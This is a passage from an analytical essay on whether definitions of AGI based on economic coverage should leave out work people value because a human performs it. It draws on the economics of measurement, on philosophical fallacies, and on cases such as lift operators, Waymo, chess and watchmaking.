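The first step is true of HLMI but not of every definition. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays about AGI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, asked readers to imagine that for any job a human can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. He then counted as AGI any AI systems that "power a comparably profound transformation", economic or otherwise, and systems that caused human extinction would qualify automatically.

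Beckstead added that AI could bring about such a transformation without replacing people in 100% of jobs, "including providing emotional support". His definition has much the same result as an exclusion clause, but for a different reason. The rest of the economy could change enough to meet his definition whether machines fail to comfort people because people want a human or because the machines are bad at it.

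A definition of this kind has to keep human-provenance work in view, because the size of that work limits how fast the whole economy can grow. ParrotRobot lists a rule that economists call Domar aggregation, by which each sector's productivity growth adds to the total in proportion to the sector's revenue. In a simplified version, suppose productivity rises by 12% a year everywhere except in human-provenance work, where it doesn't rise at all:

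growth of the whole = 12% × (1 − share of human-provenance work)

The whole economy's productivity grows by 11.4% a year if that share is 5%, but by 7.9% if it is 34%. Beckstead had in mind that AI might lead to economic growth of well over 10% a year, so a strong enough preference for human work could keep the transformation smaller than that.

Many definitions fall between these two kinds. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper as well as better, and the Forecasting Research Institute sets a limit on cost and requires the system to be on sale. A pure measure of ability would ignore cost and availability. A definition can consistently include cost and exclude an audience's preference for a human, because the cost of running a machine depends on the machine and the preference does not.

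### When equal ability is only assumed

The second step, that buyers would refuse an equally capable machine, is well supported for chess, where machines already outplay every human. Few other kinds of human-provenance work have been tested this way. A robot nurse today is worse than a human one, so a patient who refuses it may be objecting to the quality of care or to the machine itself. Friis and Riley's respondents accepted the automation of many more jobs when they imagined better and cheaper AI. Much of the resistance to machines is therefore not a lasting preference for humans.

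Childcare shows the problem with leaving out whole jobs. The same respondents found the idea of automating it especially repugnant, so a survey designer might well call it culturally restricted to humans. Suppose parents pay $100 for a day of childcare: $60 for keeping the children safe, fed and clean, $25 for play and teaching, and $15 purely for having a human there. Leaving out the whole job removes all $100 from the total, so a system could qualify as AGI without being able to stop a toddler from climbing a bookcase, which requires good eyesight, quick hands and a sense of what toddlers do next. If only the $15 for the human aspect is left out, machines still have to show that they can do the other $85 worth of work.

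This is a strong reason to prefer the AI Impacts wording to GovAI's, though it is harder to apply. Parents pay for safety and human company together, and some may want a human because they think a human will notice things a machine would miss. That part of the preference is about ability and belongs with the $60. Separating it from the preference for human company requires a matched-quality test for each task. Where nobody has done one, it is safer to keep the task in the total and treat it as something machines cannot yet do.

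People's refusal to use a machine can also keep it from becoming capable. Engineers improve driverless cars by driving them on real roads, where the cars meet situations that nobody thought to simulate. If no parent will leave a child with a robot, its makers cannot learn from how it handles ordinary childcare. Equal ability might then remain hypothetical indefinitely, partly because parents refused to use the robot.

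### Winning people over

The third step treats refusal as a fact only about buyers, but in some jobs getting people to accept you is a large part of the work. Customers hang up on a bad salesperson, and pupils ignore a bad teacher. A human preacher who came across as no more credible than the robot at the temple in Singapore would not seem very good at preaching.

But people can refuse a worker for reasons unrelated to ability. For much of the 20th century, leading orchestras hired very few women, which was not evidence of how well women played. Some orchestras later held auditions behind a screen so that the judges could not see who was playing. If a listener's refusal did not make those women worse violinists, it is hard to see how it could make the robot a worse one. Unlike the women, the robot may be offering a different product, but that is a separate objection.

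One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would make people accept the machine. If a warmer voice, better timing or a ten-year record of good advice would win them over, the machine lacks an ability, and the work should count against it. If they would accept only a human, the machine's abilities are not the problem. People probably rejected Pepper, the plastic robot in Singapore, for both reasons.

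By this standard, the word "intrinsically" is essential to the AI Impacts clause. A human financial adviser has an advantage today because clients are used to trusting people, but an AI adviser could earn their trust by giving good advice for long enough. The advantage is therefore not intrinsic, and the definition should still cover the adviser's whole job. But the clause's example of what to ignore is "being accepted", which suggests a broader exclusion. A respondent who took that as a general rule would disregard much of what salespeople, teachers and politicians do.

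### Machines that do everything and the jobs that remain

Susskind's definition of AGI does not exclude work valued because a human performs it, and this omission causes a problem. He defines AGI as machines that can perform all economically useful tasks more productively than human beings, and then asks what paid work would be left for people. Comparative advantage, which is part of his answer, is consistent with this definition, because machines that are too busy with diagnoses to make lunch could still make it better than people do.

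The difficulty comes from tasks that people would keep for humans because they want a human to do them or believe a human should. If concertgoers will pay to hear a human soloist, giving a human recital is an economically useful task that machines cannot perform, let alone perform more productively. As long as such tasks remain, machines do not do everything, so AGI has not arrived by his definition.

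His distinction between outcome and process could resolve this difficulty. If a task means only its outcome, such as a well-played concerto, machines can do all tasks better and people may still care about the process. This is presumably what he intends, since he wants to know what would be left for people when machines have no technical limits. The definition then has an unstated exclusion, because "all economically useful tasks" covers every result that people pay for but not the process, which they sometimes pay for too.

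Even this reading fits sprinting badly. The outcome spectators pay for is one human running faster than all the others. A machine can produce the outcome only if it is described as covering 100 metres quickly, and hardly anyone would pay for that alone.

The AI Impacts clause also does not specify how much the remaining aspects of a job are worth. A natural rule is to count only what buyers would pay for an equally good machine version. For the client who would pay $100 an hour for a human counsellor and $70 for an equally good machine, the rule would keep $70 in the total and remove $30. It would keep almost none of a championship sprinter's pay and nearly all of an accountant's. Without such a rule, someone could exclude the requirement that the sprinter be human, still count her full pay, and credit machines with all of it for running fast.

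### A total that grows as machines improve

A second argument for leaving human-provenance work out is based on what happens to coverage under current weights, which value each kind of work according to the economy at the time of measurement. This argument does not depend on what refusal means.

Suppose human-provenance work is 5% of spending and machines can do 90% of everything else. Coverage is 0.90 × 95%, or 85.5%. Machines then improve until they can do 95% of everything else. This makes other goods so cheap that human-provenance work rises to 34% of spending, as in the earlier example, where its relative price rose a hundredfold and σ was 0.5. Coverage falls to 0.95 × 66%, or about 63%.

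| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other work that machines can do | 90% | 95% |
| Human-provenance work as a share of spending | 5% | 34% |
| Coverage, current weights | 85.5% | 62.7% |
| Coverage, human-provenance work left out | 90% | 95% |
| Coverage, weights fixed at the earlier date | 85.5% | 90.3% |

With a threshold of 80%, these machines would have been AGI only until they improved. In an extreme case of Trammell's first model, human work could receive 99% of spending because machines had made everything else so plentiful. Machines able to do all the other work would then have a coverage of 1%. If work were weighted by wages instead of spending, coverage could fall to zero, since nobody would earn wages for work that machines had taken over completely.

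Leaving out human-provenance work prevents this, but the same problem can arise with other work. A commenter who disagreed with ParrotRobot worried about a world in which AI did remote work for almost nothing while human manual work stayed valuable. For example, an economy might consist of $80 of desk work and $20 of plumbing, with customers who don't care whether the plumber is human. AI learns to do all the desk work, so its coverage is 80%. Competition then cuts the price of desk work by 90%, and people buy the same amount as before. Desk work is now worth $8 out of a total of $28, and coverage has fallen to 29%.

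ParrotRobot replied that people in such a world would not say they had AGI, because AI couldn't do most of the work they saw humans doing. That is a fair defence of current weights for plumbing, where the low figure reflects a real inability, but it is much less convincing for human-provenance work. If people spent their days singing and cooking for each other while machines able to do everything else ran the farms, hospitals and laboratories, they might well say that AGI had arrived. Someone who prefers current weights therefore has a particular reason to leave out human-provenance work but keep plumbing.

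### Fixing the weights instead

The alternative is to keep all work in the total and weight it by its value in the economy of one stated year. With these fixed weights, coverage in the table rises from 85.5% to 90.3% as the machines improve, because human-provenance work stays at 5% however much people later spend on it. Fixed weights also solve the plumbing problem, since desk work keeps its original value of $80.

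Some definitions already tie the tasks or the human standard to a particular time. GovAI's definition does both, referring to tasks that are economically relevant "today" and to the median human "today". The Forecasting Research Institute's sets only the standard, at human performance in 2025. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL don't specify a year. A respondent could take "all occupations" to include occupations that don't exist yet, which might contribute to the late dates for FAOL, although "every task" in the HLMI definition could be read the same way.

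The drawback of fixed weights is that they give no value to new kinds of work and make the result depend on the year chosen. ParrotRobot points out that more than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture. With weights from that time, combine harvesters would come close to meeting the charter's definition of AGI. Togelius gives the opposite example of a modern language model taken back to the distant past with a computer and a big battery, where it would be of little economic use because it could not milk cows or harvest wheat. Such a model would cover almost none of the work weighted by the economy of the year 1000, even though it covers a good deal weighted by that of 2025.

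Using a recent year such as 2025 avoids the worst of this problem for now, but that year will eventually become outdated too. Fixing the weights keeps the share of human-provenance work from growing, but someone still has to decide whether that share started at 2% or 7% of all wages.

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem because what people buy keeps changing, so they periodically update the basket of goods they track. Forecasters could likewise update their list of occupations, say every ten years. The count would then include new jobs, but also any growth in human-provenance work, so coverage could drop at each update even though no machine had become worse at anything. Forecasters would therefore still need an exclusion clause, even with updated weights.

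Togelius has a more basic objection, which choosing a particular year would not answer. He calls it preposterous to claim that any technology could outperform people at whatever work they invent in response to it. If people always move to work that machines can't do, machines will never do most of the work that people are doing at any given time.

This has been true of every technology so far, because each one could do only some of what people can do. Farm workers displaced by tractors could become clerks, since a tractor cannot keep accounts. If a machine matched people in every ability, people might still invent new jobs, and comparative advantage might keep them in some old ones, but the machine could do those jobs too. The only new work it could not take over would be work that people valued because a human did it. In that limiting case, only human-provenance work would move Togelius's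 goalpost, and an exclusion clause would stop it from moving.

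## Whether leaving it out begs the question

An exclusion clause keeps a machine's status as AGI from depending on audiences' tastes, but anyone who wants to announce AGI early can also use it as an excuse. If hospitals reject a machine, its makers can say that nursing never counted. Critics can accuse the makers of begging the question, and people who insist on counting work valued because a human performs it face a similar accusation.

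To beg the question is to assume what one's argument is supposed to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes several versions. In the simplest, the premise repeats the conclusion in other words. Another version depends on a disputed term. Suppose everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder treats the disputed point as settled. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the argument gives people who doubted the premise no reason to change their minds.

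A definition can't beg the question by itself, because it isn't an argument. AI Impacts may ask forecasters about any milestone it likes. But someone who uses a definition to argue that a machine has or hasn't reached AGI can beg the question, and "human-provenance work" is then the disputed term, like "murder" in the example.

### Two charges of circularity

A company could claim that its machines can do all work except human-provenance work. If a critic points out that hospitals still hire human nurses, the company can reply that patients like people to nurse them, so nursing doesn't count. It can give the same reply about nannies, salespeople and plumbers. The company could defend the same claim about a pocket calculator by excluding all the work the calculator can't do. If machines can do $58 of the economy's $100 of work, the company can exclude the other $42 and say that its machines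 can do 100% of the remaining $58.

Philosophers call a closely related move "no true Scotsman", in which someone defends a claim against a counterexample by changing what the claim means. For example, a man claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, meets one who does, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would.

The company may be right that a refusal based purely on a preference for humans is no evidence either way about a machine's ability. But it is wrong to assume that patients refuse a robot nurse for that reason, since they might be refusing it because it drops them.

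A similar objection can be made to including such work. A sceptic argues that people pay for recitals by human musicians, that no machine can give one, and that machines therefore can't do all valuable work, so AGI is impossible. This argument doesn't depend on what machines can do, so no advance in robotics could refute it. The sceptic has assumed that being human is part of a musician's work, which is the point in dispute.

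The sceptic's conclusion is also easy to misunderstand. If AGI means machines that do everything people pay for, including being human, it will never exist. But people who hear that AGI is impossible will probably think that machines will never match human abilities, which doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this kind of shift between two meanings equivocation.

The company can't count any failure against a machine if it follows its own reasoning, and the sceptic likewise can't accept any success as enough. Both avoid finding out what buyers would do if offered an equally good machine.

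In practice, the company's mistake can do more damage. The sceptic can add to the count only what people spend on work valued because a human does it, which matters little unless the threshold is close to 100%. The company can apply its excuse to any job that machines do badly, so it has no such limit.

### Preferences that faded

Past cases offer a rough test of claims that customers will always want a human, and the best-known is that of lift operators. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), a lift that needed no operator existed by 1900, but people who stepped into it walked straight out and looked for the operator. Fortune (2024) reports that people resisted such lifts for roughly 50 years. In 1945 a strike by operators brought New York to a halt and cost the city $100 million in taxes.

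In a 1953 press clipping collected by Pessimists Archive, the president of a local branch of the lift operators' union, with 4,000 members, argued for keeping operators by telling tenants that they could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in their buildings. Tenants and landlords evidently decided they could do without operators. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Over the last 60 years, automation has totally eliminated just one*, reports the economist James Bessen's finding that lift operator is the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census to have since disappeared because of automation.

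Lift passengers seem mainly to have wanted to arrive safely, and even the union leader appealed to safety rather than companionship. Yet someone writing an exclusion clause in 1900 might well have listed lift operators among the workers people wanted to be human.

It is less clear whether the passengers of 1900 were being unreasonable. The Health Care Blog cites an engineer who dates the first lift without an operator to 1950, in an office building in Dallas, two years after automatic doors. The 1900 and 1950 dates could both be right if the earlier lifts were simple ones for quiet buildings. If nobody could make a busy office lift safe without an operator until about 1950, much of the 50-year resistance was due to a capability gap. The blog also says that operators had gradually become more like concierges, who helped passengers find the right floor and made them more comfortable. The job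 disappeared even though people might value this sort of human contact for itself.

Slow automation doesn't necessarily mean that customers prefer a human. Imas told Patel that replacing telephone operators took from 1920 to 1940, although the technology already existed. Callers couldn't use automatic dialling until the telephone company installed it, so the fact that many operators still had jobs in 1930 isn't evidence that callers liked talking to them.

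Taxi passengers do have a choice in cities where Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, competes with human drivers. Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that the company gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reached 500,000 less than two years later. FutureSearch notes that Waymo's public figure then stopped rising, and that a spokesperson still gave it as "over half a million" in November 2026. But state data suggest that the service was still growing, at least in California. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, the most in any month so far.

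A 2025 survey by Obi, a company that compares fares, found that 70% of riders who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, even though, according to Automotive World, Waymo's rides cost on average 31% more than Uber's and 41% more than Lyft's. People who try a driverless taxi are probably already keener on the idea, so the share among passengers in general may be lower.

The two services also differ in quality. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports the company's own safety figures, which cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. A passenger who slightly prefers a human driver might still choose Waymo for its safety record.

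Her choice nonetheless limits how strong that preference can be. Suppose she pays $26.20 for a Waymo when an Uber would have cost $20. The Waymo must be worth at least $6.20 more to her. If its safety and privacy are worth $10 to her, her provenance premium for a human driver can't be more than $3.80.

Human drivers still carry most ride-hailing passengers in the US. Some may have a lasting preference for a human driver, but many live where no driverless service operates.

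### Preferences that lasted

Chess is the best example of a lasting preference for human performers. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments, sponsors and press coverage would survive once people thought the best player was a machine. They did, as the money at stake in the 2024 title match shows. Fans have had plenty of time to get used to stronger and cheaper machine players, so unfamiliarity with machines can't be the only reason they are interested in human players. Someone who left the human element of chess out of a definition of AGI in 1997 would have been right to do so.

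Theatre has survived more than a century of competition from film. In the 2024–25 season, Broadway theatres sold about 14.7 million tickets for a record $1.89 billion. But Trammell notes in his Forethought essay that people spend much more on films in total, although a theatre ticket often costs more than a cinema ticket. A preference can therefore last while most of the money goes to the alternative. Theatre is also a less direct test than chess, because films have human actors too. Its survival shows that some people will pay to be in the room with the actors, but not how they would respond to an equally good robot on stage.

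Lift attendants and taxi drivers were a means of getting somewhere, while chess fans follow the human players themselves. This distinction is much easier to apply with hindsight than in a forecast. In 1900 someone could have insisted that passengers enjoyed having a uniformed attendant look after them, and nobody could have proved otherwise until people had ridden in lifts without one. A few famous cases also can't show how often such preferences last.

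Even a lasting preference may not be absolute. Susskind doubts that such preferences are, and finds it unlikely that people would always insist on a human doctor for a diagnosis, or even on a human judge. A patient might want a human to read her scan if human and machine both miss one tumour in 50, but change her mind if the machine misses only one in 5,000. She would still have preferred a human at equal accuracy, but she values the added accuracy more. This is a reason for definitions to subtract a certain amount of value from the total instead of treating her scan as work that machines can never take over.

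His point doesn't apply to everyone. People who believe that only a human may send someone to prison might keep that belief however much a machine improved sentencing. A machine also can't offer sprint fans a better human championship, though the fans could still lose interest and spend their money on something else.

### Conditions for a fair exclusion

An honest exclusion has to leave open the possibility that machines fail, without making it impossible for them to succeed. Five conditions would help.

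Whoever writes the definition should set the criterion for excluding work before anyone knows where machines will fall short. The company that excused its failures one by one broke this rule. AI Impacts comes closer to following it. Grace and colleagues describe their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys as very similar, and they kept all the tasks from 2016, including any they thought AI could already do. But their exclusion clause is vague, which leaves room for argument later. Publishing a list of jobs, with the share of each that the clause removes, would reduce that room. Medical researchers face a similar temptation to redefine success after seeing their results, so many register what they will measure before a trial begins.

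Work should stay in the total until a matched-quality test provides evidence for excluding it. The passengers who walked out of the lift refused a machine, but their refusal didn't show why. This rule puts the burden of proof on people who want to exclude something, which is fair because they are asking for an exception. But once a good test has found a provenance premium, sceptics can't keep treating the work as something machines are not yet clever enough to do.

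A fair exclusion also removes only the aspects of a job that are valued because a human performs them, rather than the whole job. A childcare robot, for example, still has to keep toddlers safe even if parents want a human there. Bessen found that automation took over tasks in many occupations but eliminated only one, which suggests that most jobs are mixed in this way.

Researchers should repeat their tests as people gain experience with machines. Someone who has never been in a driverless taxi can only guess whether she would miss the driver. Asking the same people before their first ride and after their twentieth would be better. The premium could rise as well as fall, since people might discover what they valued about a human only after doing without one. Researchers can change the exclusions after seeing how machines perform without breaking the rule about setting the criterion in advance,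 if they also set the dates of the new tests in advance and the results change only how much value the criterion removes, not the criterion itself.

Anyone who reports coverage should give it both with and without the excluded work, so that people who reject the exclusion can use the figure that includes it. Publishing both takes almost no extra effort, and it shows when a claim to have reached AGI depends entirely on the exclusion.

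### Three ways to count the same machines

A simple economy shows how much the method can matter. It has 100 units of work, measured by value:

- Ordinary work, such as bookkeeping, makes up 60 units, of which machines can do 48.
- Mixed services, such as nursing and teaching, make up 30 units. Of these, 10 are provenance premium. Machines can do 10 of the other 20.
- Purely human-provenance work, such as championship sport, makes up 10 units, and machines can do none of it.

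| What the count leaves out | Work machines can do | All work counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 100 | 58% |
| Only the human aspects | 58 | 80 | 72.5% |
| Mixed services and purely human-provenance work, whole | 48 | 60 | 80% |

With a threshold of 75%, these machines are AGI only if the definition excludes both groups entirely. The rise from 58% to 72.5% is defensible because it comes from removing 20 units that no machine could do, however capable. The further rise to 80% comes from ignoring the 20 units of mixed services in which buyers care only about results. Machines can do only half of that work, which is a real weakness.

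Removing whole groups can also hide progress. Suppose machines improve until they can do 18 of those 20 units, so that nurses and teachers need to do little except provide human company. Coverage rises from 58% to 66% when everything is counted, and from 72.5% to 82.5% when only the human aspects are removed. It stays at 80% when both groups are left out entirely, even though the machines have become much more useful in hospitals and schools.

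The sceptic's circularity also applies here. If machines could do everything except the work that requires being human, their coverage would be 80% with everything counted, below a 90% threshold. Under either of the other methods, it would be 100%.

### Five jobs

Athletics reserved its titles for humans long before robots could run, so nobody wrote the rule to excuse slow robots. It is also easy to measure a robot's speed separately from its eligibility for a medal. One milestone in Grace and colleagues' survey, for example, is a two-legged robot that beats humans in a 5-kilometre city race. A fair count of the paid work AGI must be able to do would therefore leave out nearly all of a champion sprinter's prize money, and few people would dispute this.

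**Priest.** Catholic rules on who may celebrate Mass are also much older than AI. Believers hold that a Mass without a priest would not be a Mass, so for them the rules are more than a legal restriction like the one on bus drivers. It is fair to remove the rites from the count and keep the parish accounts. Sermons and counselling are still in dispute. People who agree with Pope Leo about homilies would remove preaching as well, while those who go to church for instruction or advice might keep it.

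A hospice nurse's work includes giving the right dose of morphine and noticing when it stops working. These tasks plainly depend on ability, so they stay in the count. Whether to count keeping a dying patient company is disputed. The experiments with labelled messages suggest that some people would value a human more here, but reading a message is very different from having someone at the bedside, so this part should also stay in the count for now. Repeating the test at the bedside would be difficult because a dying patient has little time to get used to a machine, so researchers would have to rely on people with long illnesses or on relatives. Even an excellent test might not show whether a patient who wants a carer with feelings specifically wants a human.

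**Barista.** This is the easiest of the five jobs to test. A café could offer the same drink at the same price and speed from a human or a robot, and regular customers would soon know which they preferred. The Starbucks reversal was not a test of this kind, so the whole job should stay in the count until someone runs one. Suppose a test showed that customers would pay 30 cents extra for a human to make a $5 coffee, of which $1.50 pays for the barista's work. The premium is 6% of the price but 20% of the barista's pay. If the count weights work by wages and the whole premium goes to the barista, it should remove 20% of the job.

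**Watchmaker.** Quartz watches, on sale since 1969, are cheaper and keep better time than mechanical ones. Employment in the Swiss watch industry fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to just over 30,000 in the mid-1980s. Mechanical watches later recovered as luxury goods and now account for most of the value of Swiss watch exports. As with chess, people still pay for something that a machine has surpassed, but watch buyers may want the mechanism, the brand or the rarity rather than a person's work, and factories already make many parts by machine. A fair test would compare two identical, equally rare mechanical watches from the same maker, one assembled by a person and the other by a robot. Without such a test, watchmaking belongs in the total, though collectors might disagree. Most owners who send a watch for repair presumably just want it to work.

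### Testing before the machines exist

A serious objection to these conditions is that nobody can compare a human nurse with an equally good robot, because no such robot exists. Researchers can ask people to imagine one, but the answers may depend more on how people picture the robot than on what they would actually choose. If work must be counted until someone can test it properly, the exclusion will be useless for many of the jobs people argue about most.

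Researchers can sometimes match the quality of human and machine work without waiting for a better machine. They could compare today's machine with a human who is no better, such as a trainee counsellor whose sessions get the same ratings from independent judges. They could also have a human do the work while participants believe a machine is doing it, as when a nurse operates a robot from another room so that it has her skill but appears to act alone. The first method is limited because a client's premium for a mediocre human may differ from her premium for an excellent one. The second would be hard to justify if it meant deceiving sick people about who is caring for them.

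Where researchers can't match quality, they can still report the lowest and highest premiums that fit the evidence. For the client who would pay $100 for a human counsellor and $40 for today's machine, the provenance premium must be between zero and $60 if the machine is worse and the client doesn't dislike humans as such. In chess, machines play better than humans, so if fans would still pay $20 more to watch humans, the premium at equal quality is probably at least $20.

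Researchers can also put bounds on coverage in the economy of 100 units. Suppose they knew that machines could do 10 of the 30 units of mixed services but did not know why buyers still wanted humans for the other 20. If the whole 20 were a capability gap, only the 10 units of purely human-provenance work should be excluded from the total, and coverage would be 58 ÷ 90, or 64.4%. If the whole 20 were provenance premium, they should be excluded too, and coverage would be 58 ÷ 70, or 82.9%. An honest report would give this range, along with the 58% coverage when nothing is excluded.

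Even a range this wide is enough to judge the machines against some thresholds. At either end of it, they pass a threshold of "most" work and fail one of 90%, so further tests would make no difference. With a threshold of 75%, nobody could yet say whether they were AGI, but researchers wouldn't have to divide up the 20 units exactly to find out. If they showed that at least 8 reflected things that machines did badly, the top of the range would fall to 58 ÷ 78, or 74.4%, and the machines would fail.
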